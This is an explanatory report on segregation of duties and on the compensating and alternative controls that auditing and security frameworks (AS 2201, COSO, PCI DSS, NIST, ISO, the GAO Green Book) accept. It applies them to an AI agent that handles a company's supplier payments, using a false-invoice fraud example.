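# Compensating Controls for AI Agents When Duties Cannot Be Segregated

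## Segregation of duties and the controls used in its place

Segregation of duties is the internal control principle of dividing the steps of a transaction among different parties so that no one party can both cause an error or fraud and conceal it. Accountants sort the steps into four duties: authorising a transaction, recording it, holding the asset it concerns, and reconciling the records. A party that holds two or more of these has incompatible duties.

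The *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019), published by the Center for Audit Quality, a US policy organisation for public-company auditors, gives two reasons for segregating duties. Two people are less likely to collude than one person is to misbehave alone, and two people are less likely to make the same mistake. Both reasons assume that the parties fail independently.

An office of two or three people often cannot divide the work this way. Auditors and standard-setters have long let such organisations rely on other controls, mostly checks that a manager makes afterwards. Companies have now begun to hand whole processes to AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools and little human input. The same controls may be useful there too.

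### A payables clerk with all four duties

Accounts payable is the function that pays a firm's suppliers. Suppose one clerk in a small firm can create a supplier in the accounting system, enter and approve its invoice, pay the invoice and reconcile the bank account. Creating the supplier and entering the invoice are recording, and approving the invoice is authorising. Paying counts as holding the asset, since whoever can release a payment controls the cash. Reconciling means comparing the bank statement with the firm's books at the end of the month.

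To steal $4,800, the clerk creates a supplier called Harbour Cleaning and lists their own bank account number in its record. The clerk then enters an invoice for cleaning that nobody did, approves it and pays it. At the end of the month, the bank statement and the books both show $4,800 going out, so the reconciliation balances. Honest mistakes can get through the same way. If the clerk accidentally enters an invoice twice, nobody else sees the duplicate before the second payment goes out.

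Moving any one duty to a colleague closes off part of this.

| Duty that moves to a colleague | Fraud the clerk can no longer commit alone | Error the colleague may catch |
|---|---|---|
| Creating suppliers | Inventing a supplier, or swapping a real supplier's bank details for the clerk's own | A mistyped account number |
| Approving invoices | Billing the firm for goods or work it never received | A wrong price, or the same invoice entered twice |
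| Paying | Sending out money with no approved invoice behind it | A payment for the wrong amount |
| Reconciling the bank account | Hiding a withdrawal that the books omit or misstate | A payment the clerk forgot to record, or a mistake by the bank |

A bank reconciliation cannot detect an improper payment if the books and the bank record it in the same way. According to the Center for Audit Quality, a reconciliation can find payments in the books that never reached the bank, and withdrawals at the bank that never reached the books. Even an independent person reconciling the account would have passed the Harbour Cleaning payment, because its date, amount and payee match in both records and only the invoice behind it is false.

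### Preventive and detective controls

A colleague who takes over supplier creation, approval or payment can stop an improper payment before the money leaves, while one who takes over the reconciliation can only find it afterwards. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, makes this distinction in *AS 2201*, its standard for auditing internal control. *AS 2201* defines preventive controls as those meant to keep errors or fraud from occurring, and detective controls as those meant to find errors or fraud that have already occurred. For a payment, the dividing line is when the transaction takes effect.

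Most working systems mix the two. A gold mine in COSO's *Internal Control over Financial Reporting* (2006) keeps its gold in a vault with two locks, and the mill manager and the production manager each know only one of the combinations. The vault stands in a room that few people may enter. Those are preventive controls. An internal auditor also weighs the gold every week and compares the weight with a log, which is a detective control. (COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is a joint body of US associations of accountants, auditors and financial executives. Its framework is the usual reference for internal control in American companies.)

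For an auditor, all these controls support internal control over financial reporting, the processes that give reasonable assurance that a company's financial statements are reliable. A control deficiency is a gap in the design or operation of a control that could let a misstatement through. A deficiency is a material weakness if it leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be prevented or detected. A misstatement is material if its size or nature would matter to a reasonable user of the statements. A company with even one material weakness must report its internal control as ineffective.

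A firm that cannot segregate duties therefore starts with a likely deficiency, and it can respond in two ways. An alternative control meets the objective of segregation by other means, so it can remove the deficiency. A compensating control limits the harm from the deficiency without removing it. The PCAOB uses "alternative controls" when discussing companies with few accounting staff and "compensating controls" when discussing how auditors judge the severity of a deficiency. Elsewhere, people use "compensating control" for any substitute.

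Before accepting a substitute control, auditors assess its precision, design effectiveness and operating effectiveness. Precision is the size of the smallest misstatement the control can reliably prevent or detect. The design is effective if the control would meet its objective when people operate it as prescribed. Its operation is effective if the control worked that way over the period and the person performing it had the necessary authority and competence.

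### The usual substitutes

The most familiar substitute is an independent reconciliation, or at least an independent review of one. The Alaska Department of Commerce's *Segregation of Duties in a Small Office* divides the work between two people: the clerk writes the cheques and reconciles the bank statement, while the director signs the cheques and reviews the reconciliation. The COSO guidance describes a stricter arrangement at a restaurant operator, where the person who prepares cheques and records payments neither opens nor reconciles the bank statement. A reconciliation may be worth little if the person doing it also records transactions or holds the assets, because its value depends on independence.

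Small-business owners who take on a control duty most often choose a different one, signing cheques, and some stop there, according to *Segregation Of Duties* from the ACFE, the professional association of fraud examiners. The association advises them also to open the bank statements and to review, perhaps quarterly, credit memos, journal entries and changes to the supplier master file. In the payables example, the review of the supplier file matters most, because an owner who reads a short list of new suppliers has a fair chance of asking who Harbour Cleaning is.

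That kind of check is a management review control, in which a manager examines a report, a reconciliation or a set of transactions and follows up whatever looks wrong. In a fine-grained review, the manager reads a list of individual transactions, or picks some and asks for the supporting documents. Where a firm cannot practically limit access to its accounting records, COSO suggests close monitoring of the records themselves. In a modern system, those records would include the log of who created each supplier and who approved each invoice. In a coarse review, the manager compares totals with expectations, such as actual spending with the monthly budget. If the firm budgets $2,000 a month for cleaning, an extra $4,800 stands out, but an extra $150 probably does not.

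Any such review depends on the report the manager reads. PCAOB staff give an example in *An Audit of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2009). Senior managers at a company with a small finance department use reports from a packaged accounting system to look for misstatements. The vendor programmed the reports, and nobody at the company can alter them. The auditor also establishes that the managers have no incompatible duties that would impair their ability to detect misstatements.

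An exception report lists only the transactions that break a rule or cross a threshold, so the manager does not have to read everything. COSO describes a $100 million maker of optical products whose two purchasing staff can each send vendors purchase orders of up to $5,000 without anyone reviewing them first. The controller reads a report of every inventory purchase priced more than 15% above the current average cost. The company also has a receiving clerk who reports unusual stock movements, an inventory clerk who tracks stock levels, and a payables clerk who matches each invoice to a purchase order and a receiving report before paying it. An exception report finds only what its rule describes. A rule that lists suppliers created and paid within the same week would catch Harbour Cleaning, but one that lists invoices over $5,000 would miss its $4,800 invoice.

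In an asset count, a manager counts the stock or equipment and compares the result with the books. This works well for physical assets but is of little use for services such as cleaning, because a false invoice for a service involves no asset that can be counted.

The remaining option is to give one duty to an outsider, such as a bookkeeping firm that does the clerk's bank reconciliations. The PCAOB staff also mention companies that outsource an entire function, such as processing payroll or handling cash receipts. Unlike the checks above, outsourcing separates the duties instead of compensating for the lack of separation.

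Some substitute controls act before a problem occurs. The Minnesota Office of the State Auditor's *Segregation of Duties*, advice for towns and cities too small to divide the accounting work, recommends cancelling invoices so that nobody pays them twice. One company in the COSO guidance uses software to print signatures on its cheques, and its chief executive and chief financial officer must review the pending payments before the cheques print.

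### Where the fallback comes from

Written guidance on this fallback came out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 requires a public company's management to assess the company's internal control over financial reporting every year and publish the result. Smaller companies had particular trouble complying, and the chief accountant of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, asked COSO for guidance on applying its 1992 framework to them. COSO published the guidance in June 2006.

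COSO listed the difficulty of finding enough people to segregate duties first among the challenges for such companies. It named four things managers can do about it: review reports of detailed transactions, review selected transactions against their documents, count assets periodically, and check reconciliations. COSO reasoned that segregation is "not an end in itself" but a means of reducing a risk, so management may ask whether other controls reduce the same risk far enough. It added the condition that people must apply those controls conscientiously enough to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

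On January 23, 2009, the PCAOB (2009) announced its staff's views on auditing internal control in smaller public companies, revising a draft from October 2007. The document is not binding; its first page states that the Board has neither adopted nor approved it as a rule. In Chapter 4, on segregation of duties, the staff accept that a company with few employees may meet the same objectives through outside parties or through management oversight and review, and they tell the auditor to evaluate whether the substitute meets them. They also caution that senior managers in a small company are often well placed to override the controls, so the effectiveness of their reviews depends heavily on what the company does to limit that risk.

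Throughout, the reason for the concession is a shortage of people, which a large company that chooses to deploy an agent may not have.

### The storeroom in Example 4-1

Chapter 4 contains one worked case, which the staff adapted from COSO. A supplier of office furnishings keeps key components in a locked storeroom. The storekeeper has access to both the storeroom and the related accounting records, and so could take components and adjust the records to match.

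The company responds with several controls. The purchasing manager periodically spot-checks the components and reconciles them to the inventory ledger, which lists the items, and the general ledger, the firm's master accounts. The year-end stock count also includes the components. Access controls in the accounting software prevent the storekeeper from entering transactions in the general ledger or changing the related balances there.

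A hypothetical example shows how the controls depend on each other. Suppose the storeroom should hold 100 components at $50 each, and the storekeeper takes ten. A spot-check would find 90 on the shelf but 100 in the inventory ledger, so a careful storekeeper would first reduce that ledger to 90, perhaps by recording ten components as scrapped. The general ledger would still show $5,000 of stock, however, and the purchasing manager's reconciliation would show $500 missing. Without the software block, the storekeeper could lower the general ledger to $4,500 as well. All the figures would then agree, and the manager's spot-check would find nothing, even if it were done just as diligently.

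The example combines detective controls with a preventive control that they depend on. The block also partly segregates duties, since it takes one recording power away from the person who holds the stock. In the original version, COSO counted both the spot-checks and the access restriction as compensating controls, and its restriction was wider, allowing only people without storeroom access to enter transactions or modify the related balances. In the PCAOB staff's version, the auditor observes the year-end count, inspects the paperwork for some of the spot-checks and reconciliations, follows up discrepancies, and evaluates the access controls separately.

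### An agent in the clerk's place

In an agent-run process, an AI agent carries out the steps that an employee would otherwise perform. For example, an agent doing a payables clerk's job might receive an invoice by email from a supplier that isn't on file. It creates a supplier record from the details on the invoice, then enters the invoice, approves it, and instructs the bank to pay. At the end of the month, it downloads the bank statement and matches each line to the books. The agent performs every step by calling a software tool, using access that the company has given it.

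*How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break*, an October 2026 article in the trade publication PYMNTS, warns that a company that gives an AI access to email, procurement, the accounting system and payment channels can collapse decades of financial controls "into one identity".

When an agent does the clerk's work, the Harbour Cleaning fraud can happen without a dishonest clerk. An outsider can email the false invoice, and if the agent mistakes it for a real one, the agent creates the supplier, approves the bill, pays it and reconciles the payment, so the books match the bank. As in a small office, a manager could still read the list of new suppliers, go through an exception report or reconcile the account independently.

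Are compensating controls adequate when one AI agent authorises, records, pays and reconciles the same transactions, or must a separate party hold at least one of those duties even if the later review is careful?

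## What auditors of financial reporting require of a substitute control

The auditor of a US public company does not report a material weakness solely because one party holds incompatible duties. Under *AS 2201*, which the PCAOB adopted in 2007, the auditor makes a series of judgements, and a substitute control can help the company at two points in that process. An amended version takes effect on December 15, 2026, but it only revises a paragraph on planning the audit and adds one at the end, leaving the paragraphs on testing controls and grading deficiencies unchanged. The amendments appear in a Federal Register notice (2025) with the PCAOB's new rules on how audit firms manage the quality of their own work.

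Suppose a company pays its suppliers $12 million a year through one AI agent. The agent creates supplier records, approves invoices, pays them and reconciles the bank account. The controller, who runs the accounting department, reads a list of new suppliers every week and compares spending with the budget every month. The auditor has set materiality at $300,000.

### Starting from the risk

Auditors start with the financial statements and identify the accounts in which a material misstatement is reasonably possible. They then ask what could go wrong in each account and look for controls that address it. The best way to do this is often a walkthrough, in which the auditor follows one transaction from its origin into the books and questions the staff who handle it. At this company, a walkthrough of one invoice would show that only the agent handles it before payment, so the auditor could question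 only the people who set up the agent about those steps.

The auditor then chooses which controls to test. Under paragraph .41, the choice depends on whether the controls, alone or together, sufficiently address the risk, not on how they are labeled. The PCAOB's examples of labels include "preventive control" and "detective control". So an auditor cannot reject the controller's weekly review just because it happens after payment, or accept it just because the company calls it a compensating control. The standard has no rule that some control must act before the money moves, and this paragraph is its best support for the view that later review can be enough.

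Controls must prevent or detect misstatements "on a timely basis". The PCAOB does not set a number of days, and it ties timeliness to the annual and interim financial statements. If the agent pays a false invoice in February and the controller finds it in March and corrects the books before the quarterly statements go out, the detection may well be timely for the auditor's purposes, even though the money could be gone.

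When a company has too few accounting staff to segregate duties, a note to paragraph .42 directs the auditor to evaluate whether its alternative controls are effective. The shortage explains why the company needs a substitute, but it does not make a weaker one acceptable. The PCAOB also does not limit alternative controls to companies with a shortage. Elsewhere in the standard, it accepts that a larger company whose operations are not complex may also meet its control objectives in its own way. A large company that chooses to give its payables to an agent could therefore argue for the same treatment, if it can show that the controls work.

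Auditors first test a control's design, assuming that whoever performs it has the necessary authority and competence. For the controller, authority would mean being able to block a supplier or suspend the agent's access to the bank. Competence would include knowing the business well enough to notice that it has no use for a second cleaning firm. A junior accountant who reads the same list every week but can only forward questions to the person who deployed the agent probably lacks the necessary authority. Paragraph .44 repeats the requirement for the test of how the control operates, and a well-designed control is deficient if the person performing it lacks authority or competence. A company may fill a gap in competence with outside help, since the auditor may consider the combined competence of staff and any third party who assists them.

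The PCAOB wrote *AS 2201* with people in mind. The standard refers to "persons" who operate controls, and defines internal control over financial reporting as a process that directors, managers and other personnel carry out. It does not address whether an AI system could be competent to perform a control.

### Evidence that the control works

The auditor needs more evidence about a control as the risk rises that it is ineffective, or that a material weakness would result if it were. Paragraph .47 lists factors that affect these risks, and several apply to the controller's review. The review depends on other controls, such as those over the accounting software that produces the supplier list, and on one person's performance and judgement. In a department of five, a colleague who approves bills might still catch a false invoice that the review missed. Here the review is nearly the only safeguard,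 so the auditor has reason to want more evidence about it than in the larger department.

The PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry less risk than a manual one if the company has effective general IT controls (those over program changes, access to programs and the running of systems). This is because a fully automated control is not prone to errors caused by fatigue or carelessness. An AI agent does not fit this category well, because it exercises judgement when it reads an invoice, and the PCAOB's list of risk factors also includes significant judgement.

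Paragraph .50 ranks the kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. Inquiry produces the least, followed by observation, inspection of documents and re-performance. Applied to the weekly supplier review, the auditor could:

- ask the controller how the review works;
- sit in while the controller does one;
- inspect past lists, with the controller's queries and the answers to them;
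- take an old list and carry out the review again independently.

Auditors can never conclude from inquiry alone that a control is effective. For small companies with little paperwork, the PCAOB allows that inquiry combined with observation, informal documents or re-performance might be enough. By the same reasoning, an agent's explanation of why it approved an invoice would count at most as an answer to an inquiry, and would not be enough by itself to show that a control is effective.

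The auditor must also test the control directly and cannot infer that it works because the audit found no misstatements. If the agent has paid 40,000 invoices with no known error, the auditor may consider that record when assessing risk and deciding how much to test. But the record does not establish that the controller would have noticed a false invoice, since there may have been none to notice. The PCAOB does accept, however, that a control can occasionally deviate from its design and still be effective.

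### Alternative and compensating controls

A substitute is called an alternative control while the auditor is deciding whether a deficiency exists, and a compensating control once the auditor has found a deficiency and is deciding how severe it is. The PCAOB's standard defines neither term, so readers have to infer the difference from what the auditor does at each stage.

A deficiency in design exists when a control necessary to meet the objective is missing, or when an existing control would not meet the objective even if it operated as designed. If the controller's review meets the objective by itself, no necessary control is missing and the auditor has no deficiency to evaluate. If the review does not fully meet the objective, the combined duties leave a deficiency, but the same review may still serve as a compensating control that keeps the deficiency from being a material weakness.

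| The controller's review | Deficiency from the combined duties | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the control objective (alternative control) | None | Nothing further on this point |
| Falls short of the objective, but would catch a misstatement that could be material (compensating control) | Remains, but is less severe than a material weakness | Tells management in writing, and also the audit committee if the deficiency is significant |
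| Would not reliably catch a material misstatement, and no other control would | Material weakness | Issues an adverse opinion on internal control |

The first two outcomes look the same to investors, because the auditor's opinion is clean in both. They differ inside the company, because a deficiency that remains can combine with others. *AS 2201* requires the auditor to consider whether several deficiencies affecting the same account add up to a material weakness, even if each is minor alone. If a company relies on a compensating control over its agent's payments, another deficiency in payables, such as weak control over access to the accounting software, is therefore more likely to result in a material weakness.

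Compensating and alternative controls differ little in practice. For example, COSO described the storekeeper spot-checks as compensating controls, and the PCAOB staff reused them in its guidance, in a chapter on alternative controls. The name matters less than whether the auditor, after examining the control, thinks a deficiency remains.

### How auditors grade what is left

The severity of a control deficiency depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will miss a misstatement, and on how large the misstatement could be. "Reasonable possibility" means anything accounting rules class as "reasonably possible" or "probable", and the auditor need not put a percentage on it. The likelihood depends on factors such as how easily someone could steal the asset (cash is easy to steal), how much judgement the amounts require and how the control interacts with others.

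The severity of a deficiency does not depend on whether a misstatement has actually occurred. To judge magnitude, the auditor considers the total of transactions exposed to the deficiency and the volume of activity, both current and expected. A false cleaning invoice costs $4,800, but the auditor starts with the $12 million of payments the agent handles. Each new process that the company hands to the agent adds to the exposed total. The PCAOB notes that small misstatements are often more likely than large ones. An account can generally be overstated by no more than its recorded amount, but an understatement could be larger.

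The auditor then considers compensating controls, which count under paragraph .68 only if they are precise enough to prevent or detect a misstatement that could be material. For this company, the relevant amount is $300,000, or a smaller sum that could be material because of its nature.

This test is rather lenient for anyone worried about individual payments. The controller could miss Harbour Cleaning every month for a year, at a cost of $57,600, and the control might still pass. The PCAOB's definition of internal control over financial reporting covers unauthorised use of a company's assets only where the effect on the financial statements could be material. An owner who wants to catch every false invoice needs a more precise control than the auditor does. People who disagree about whether later review of an agent is adequate may be applying different standards, some the auditor's and some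 the owner's.

### What makes a review precise enough

*AS 2201* gives little guidance on how to judge the precision of a management review, and auditors had trouble with this area. The Journal of Accountancy reported that PCAOB inspectors found that the firm had too little evidence for its opinion on internal control in 46 of 309 audits inspected in 2010 (about 15%). In October 2013 the PCAOB's staff issued Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11, which covers the problems that inspectors cited most often. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ) summarised it for audit firms.

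The CAQ's *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2013 Audit Cycle* lists six factors that can affect a review's precision. The controller's monthly comparison of spending with the budget illustrates them.

| Factor | In the monthly budget comparison |
|---|---|
| Objective of the review | A controller who is looking for ways to cut costs may not be looking for false invoices |
| Level of aggregation | One total for the whole company hides more than a figure for each type of expense |
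| Consistency of performance | A review that the controller skips in busy months is less reliable than one done every month |
| Correlation to relevant assertions | The comparison can show that cleaning cost more than expected, but is weak evidence on whether the cleaning took place |
| Predictability of expectations | The controller can predict rent closely, but repairs only roughly |
| Criteria for investigation | A rule to follow up differences above 10% lets smaller ones through |

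The amount of error a review can miss depends on both the level of aggregation and the criteria for investigation. The company spends $1 million a month. If the controller looks only at the total and investigates only when it exceeds the budget by more than 10%, false or mistaken payments of up to $100,000 a month can pass. At that rate, they reach the $300,000 materiality threshold in three months. The $4,800 for Harbour Cleaning is less than half a percent of the total, so nobody would notice it.

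If the controller applies the same 10% rule to 40 types of expense, each with a monthly budget of $25,000, the threshold for each falls to $2,500, and an extra $4,800 for cleaning exceeds it. This makes the rule much better at catching a thief who sends invoices for one kind of service.

It helps much less with an error that affects every payment. If the agent misreads a tax line and overpays every invoice by 5%, each type of expense goes over budget by only $1,250 a month, which is below the threshold. Over a year, the overpayments reach $600,000, twice materiality. An agent that misreads one format may well misread it every time, whereas a tired clerk might make that mistake on only some invoices. The controller could find the error by checking a few payments against their invoices, so the problem is with this review rather than with later review in general.

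The weekly list of new suppliers has the opposite strengths. Because it shows each supplier individually, it can expose even a small fraud that needs an invented supplier. It does not help if the agent changes a real supplier's bank details because of a forged email, unless the list also includes changes to existing records. A control's precision therefore depends on the risk it is meant to address. A company may need several controls rather than one, and paragraph .41 lets the auditor count them in combination.

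Under the CAQ summary, the auditor looks at the review's precision and also at how often it takes place, who performs it, what information it uses, and what steps the reviewer takes to identify, investigate and resolve significant differences. To test whether the control operates, the auditor needs evidence of those steps. A signature on the review "provides little or no evidence by itself" that the control is effective. The controller therefore needs to keep a record of which suppliers prompted a question, whom the controller called, and what the answer was. Without any recorded queries, fifty-two signed lists could mean either that the agent made no mistakes or that nobody read the lists.

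### The report behind the review

The controller reviews a list that the accounting system produces, not the transactions themselves. If the list is incomplete, even a diligent review will miss whatever was left out. Suppose the system's query includes suppliers entered through the normal screen but omits those the agent created through a software connection. Harbour Cleaning would then not appear on the list.

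For this reason, Alert No. 11 calls for separate tests of the review and the report. The effectiveness of a control that uses system-generated data depends partly on the controls over the accuracy and completeness of that data, so the auditor has to test both. To test the supplier list, the auditor could compare it with the full supplier file, check the query's logic, and find out who can change the query. The CAQ adds that a failure in the general IT controls may undermine reviews across several accounts, even though those IT controls would not catch a misstatement themselves.

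Who can change the report matters more when an agent holds the duties. In the PCAOB staff's example, managers at a small company relied on reports that the software vendor had programmed and nobody at the company could alter. An agent with broad access to the accounting system might be able to edit the query, the supplier records it draws on, or both. Even without bad intent, an agent told to tidy up duplicate suppliers could delete the record that the controller needed to see. The company would have to show that the agent lacks this access, which already means taking one power away from the party that holds all the duties.

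### Whether later guidance has changed this

The PCAOB has not replaced these rules for companies that use AI. In November 2026, its *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* listed no project to revise *AS 2201*. *All Academics Updates*, which collects its announcements, shows no new guidance on internal control between July and November.

The staff are planning guidance for auditors on what they call "super intelligence", including how a company's use of it in financial reporting affects the audit. A separate project on fraud may also deal with developments in technology, but it concerns the audit of the financial statements, and the staff are still drawing up a plan. Neither effort has yet produced a rule about agents or combined duties.

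The profession's own advice is general so far. In August 2026 the CAQ (2026) warned that "invisible AI" inside everyday accounting systems is changing how companies route and review work, and what the evidence of that work looks like. It advised companies to consider the effect on their internal controls, and recommended a new framework from FEI, an association of financial executives. An auditor who encounters a payables agent this winter will apply a standard from 2007 and staff advice from 2013.

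### How auditors judge in practice

Much of the standard depends on how auditors apply words such as "sufficiently" and "reasonable". *Audit Partner Evaluation of Compensating Controls* (Gramling, O'Donnell and Vandervelde, 2010) tested this in an experiment with 90 audit partners, who judged a compensating control that a client had put in place within one process. The experiment varied whether the client had a material weakness unrelated to that control and whether the client's overall inherent risk (the risk of misstatement before considering any controls) was high or low. It measured how precise the control had to be for the partners to consider its design effective, and how much testing they wanted.

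The partners preferred a more precise control and required more testing when there was an unrelated material weakness. The level of inherent risk affected neither judgement. The researchers tested for a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences a specific judgement, and found one only for the material weakness.

The extra testing is easy to defend because a company with one serious weakness may be careless elsewhere, and *AS 2201* calls for more evidence as risk rises. The demand for more precision is harder to justify because paragraph .68 ties precision to the size of a material misstatement, which an unrelated weakness does not obviously change. Whether an auditor accepts a compensating control over an agent will probably depend partly on the state of the company's other controls.

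Companies also assess their own controls, and they seem to be more lenient than auditors. In a 2011 study in *The Accounting Review*, Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham examined samples from several audit firms for 2004 and 2005, when companies were still new to section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Bentley University's *The Value of Auditor Testing of Internal Controls* reports that auditors rather than management detected 72% of the control deficiencies in the study. When management did find a deficiency, it often classed it as less severe than the auditor did. Many companies with clean opinions on internal control still had numerous flaws, as one would expect if deficiencies short of a material weakness stay out of the public report.

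The 72% is a share of the deficiencies that somebody found, so it excludes any that both sides missed. It also comes from the early years, and management may have improved with practice. But the finding on severity is still a concern for companies that rely on substitutes, because the manager who grades the control may also perform it. Congress has exempted many companies from having an auditor test their controls. If an exempt company depends on a compensating control, management's lenient grade may be the only assessment of that control.

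There is less evidence on small companies. In 2007 Lord & Benoit, a firm specialising in Sarbanes-Oxley compliance, studied 148 companies with revenue under $100 million that were complying with section 404 for the first time. The Journal of Accountancy's *Compliance* (2007) lists the ten leading types of material weakness the study found. The most common, at nearly two-thirds of the companies, involved accounting and disclosure controls. The list also includes the design of controls, including a lack of effective compensating controls, and inadequate account reconciliations. Reconciliation is the most familiar substitute control.

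Lord & Benoit left out companies whose controls were effective, so its figures show that missing or poor substitutes were a recurring problem among companies that failed, but not how many small companies used substitutes successfully. The published summary gives no separate percentage for compensating controls.

In *Why do Auditors Fail to Report Material Weaknesses in Internal Controls?*, Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka used confidential PCAOB data to investigate why companies often restate their accounts without having first disclosed a material weakness. One significant reason was that the auditor had failed to identify the relevant controls to evaluate. This error occurs before the auditor considers whether a control is precise enough. With an agent, an auditor could make it by testing the controller's budget review thoroughly but never asking who can alter the supplier list.

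*Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports that the four largest firms had serious deficiencies in 8% of the audits inspected in 2025, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023. The rates at the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were 34% and 33%. These figures count audits where the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the financial statements, internal control, or both, so they are not comparable with the 15% from 2010. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) calls the improvement astonishing, and its title suggests some skepticism about the results.

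All of this research concerns processes that people ran. Gramling and colleagues measured what partners ask of a control, and a partner might ask for more or less if the clerk were an agent. The deficiencies that Bedard and Graham studied arose in departments where employees made mistakes at a human pace and could explain them to an auditor. An agent can repeat one mistake across every invoice in a month, which changes both the amount exposed and the kind of review likely to catch it. None of these studies compared losses at companies that segregated duties with losses at similar companies that relied on later review, so they do not measure how much protection is lost by using a substitute control, even when the clerk is human.

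## What payment-card, security and government frameworks require

An auditor applying *AS 2201* tests whether a substitute control works, and the company does not have to prove that it could not segregate the duties. Some other frameworks require an organisation to justify the substitute first. This difference matters for AI agents because a company can usually divide an agent's work, for example by withholding one of its permissions.

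The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, applies to businesses that store, process or transmit payment card data. It does not cover paying suppliers by bank transfer, so it applies to the payables agent only by analogy. But it has the most detailed rules on compensating controls.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes a catalogue of controls called *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). A companion volume, *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B), sets the minimum controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. Federal agencies must follow both, and many companies choose to.

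ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and companies can be certified against it. ISO/IEC 27002 gives guidance on the controls that ISO 27001 lists. Federal agencies follow the Green Book, *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), issued by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The 2025 revision applies from fiscal year 2026.

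| Framework | Must the organisation show it cannot comply? | Must the substitute match the original in strength? | Who approves it? | When do they reconsider it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | Yes, with a documented technical or business constraint | Yes, with a similar level of defence | The assessor | At each annual assessment |
| NIST SP 800-53 and 800-53B | Yes, with a written reason | Yes, with equivalent or comparable protection | The authorising official | At intervals the organisation sets, and when the system changes |
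| ISO 27001 and 27002 | Only that segregation is difficult | No, but the remaining risk must be acceptable | The owner of the risk | At planned intervals, and after significant changes |
| Green Book | Only that segregation is not practical | No, but the remaining risk must be acceptable | Management | Periodically, and after significant changes |

### Could the company have split the duties?

PCI DSS has the strictest rule. A business may use a compensating control only if a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint prevents it from meeting a requirement as written. Compass IT Compliance's *PCI DSS Compensating Controls* gives the classic example of an old system that its owner cannot update. In *All About INFI*, O'Connor and Bloomfield, two managers at the PCI Security Standards Council, say that business convenience is not a constraint and poor planning is not a valid reason.

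Suppose the company in the payables example gives its agent all four duties because invoices then go through faster. The company would fail at this point because its reason is convenience, however good the controller's review is.

The company would have a better case if its accounting software gave full rights to any program that connects to it, because that is a technical constraint. But if the company bought the software last year to run an agent on it, an assessor could reasonably call the problem poor planning. The constraint also wouldn't explain the agent's access to the bank, which the accounting software doesn't require.

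The controller's weekly review makes the company's position harder to defend. A controller who has time to read the list of new suppliers after the agent has paid them probably has time to read it before. The main drawback would be that new suppliers wait up to a week for their first payment.

NIST's rule is similar. Under its baselines guidance, an organisation that uses a compensating control must explain why it could not use the baseline control. Here the baseline control is AC-5, separation of duties, which requires an organisation to identify the duties it needs to separate and to set access rights that support the separation. Cost might explain why the company could not do this, but a mere preference would not. *3.2 tailoring baseline security controls*, from the superseded Revision 4 of SP 800-53, accepted that a baseline control may not be cost-effective for a particular system. AC-5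 is in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one, so the operator of a low-impact system would not have to explain its absence. However, a system that pays out $12 million a year would be hard to class as low-impact.

The ISO wording is looser. Control 5.3 says that organisations should keep conflicting duties apart, but ISO 27002 acknowledges that small organisations may struggle to. *27002*, a set of online notes close to the standard's wording, suggests other controls "whenever it is difficult to segregate", such as activity monitoring, audit trails and management supervision. ISMS.online's *Control 5.3 Segregation of Duties* paraphrases this as the stricter condition that segregation is "not possible". Under either wording, the company has a weak case for relying on other controls, since removing a permission from an agent is much easier than hiring a second clerk. But ISO 27002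 is guidance, and the company initially decides for itself whether it meets the condition.

Under GAO's Green Book, management designs alternative control activities where segregation is not practical "because of limited personnel or other factors". "Other factors" can include reasons besides a staff shortage, but a preference not to segregate does not make segregation impractical. An agency with a payables agent and an available controller should therefore fail this test too. However, nobody outside management has to agree before the agent starts work, and an auditor might not raise the issue until a year later.

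PCI DSS offers a second route for a business with no constraint. RSI Security's *Which is Better* compares this route, the "customized approach", with compensating controls. The business designs its own controls to meet a requirement's stated objective. It must write a risk analysis for each control, and the assessor designs tests to fit. The approach is closer to an alternative control than to a compensating control, because the business has to meet the objective in full. A company that simply prefers to leave an agent's duties together could try the same argument under other frameworks, but it would have to show that its controls do everything segregation would.

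### How strong the substitute must be

A PCI DSS compensating control must meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement and provide a similar level of defence. NIST similarly requires the organisation to explain how the substitute gives equivalent protection. Both frameworks compare the substitute with the control it replaces, whereas *AS 2201* requires it to be precise enough to prevent or detect a misstatement that could be material.

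The difference is large for the payables agent. A review that misses Harbour Cleaning every month can still pass under *AS 2201*, but a separate person approving new suppliers would have had a good chance of stopping the first payment. A monthly review of total spending is clearly weaker than that approval. A weekly review of the supplier list comes closer because it could expose Harbour Cleaning after one payment, though an assessor might or might not accept it as a similar level of defence. Reviewing the same list before the agent pays would be easier to justify.

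One of the two conditions PCI DSS adds is that a compensating control must go beyond the standard's other requirements, so a business cannot count something it already has to do for the item in question. If the standard required the payables company to compare its spending with the budget, that comparison would not count, but a supplier review that the standard does not require could.

The substitute must also address any additional risk from not meeting the requirement. One such risk is that a forged email could lead the agent to change a real supplier's bank details, so the controller's list would have to show these changes as well as new suppliers.

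GAO and ISO use a looser measure, which is whether the organisation finds the remaining risk acceptable. GAO ties a control's precision to risk tolerance, so an agency that will accept very few improper payments needs a more precise control. An agency could in principle set its tolerance high enough for a weak review to pass, but it would have to defend that choice to its auditors.

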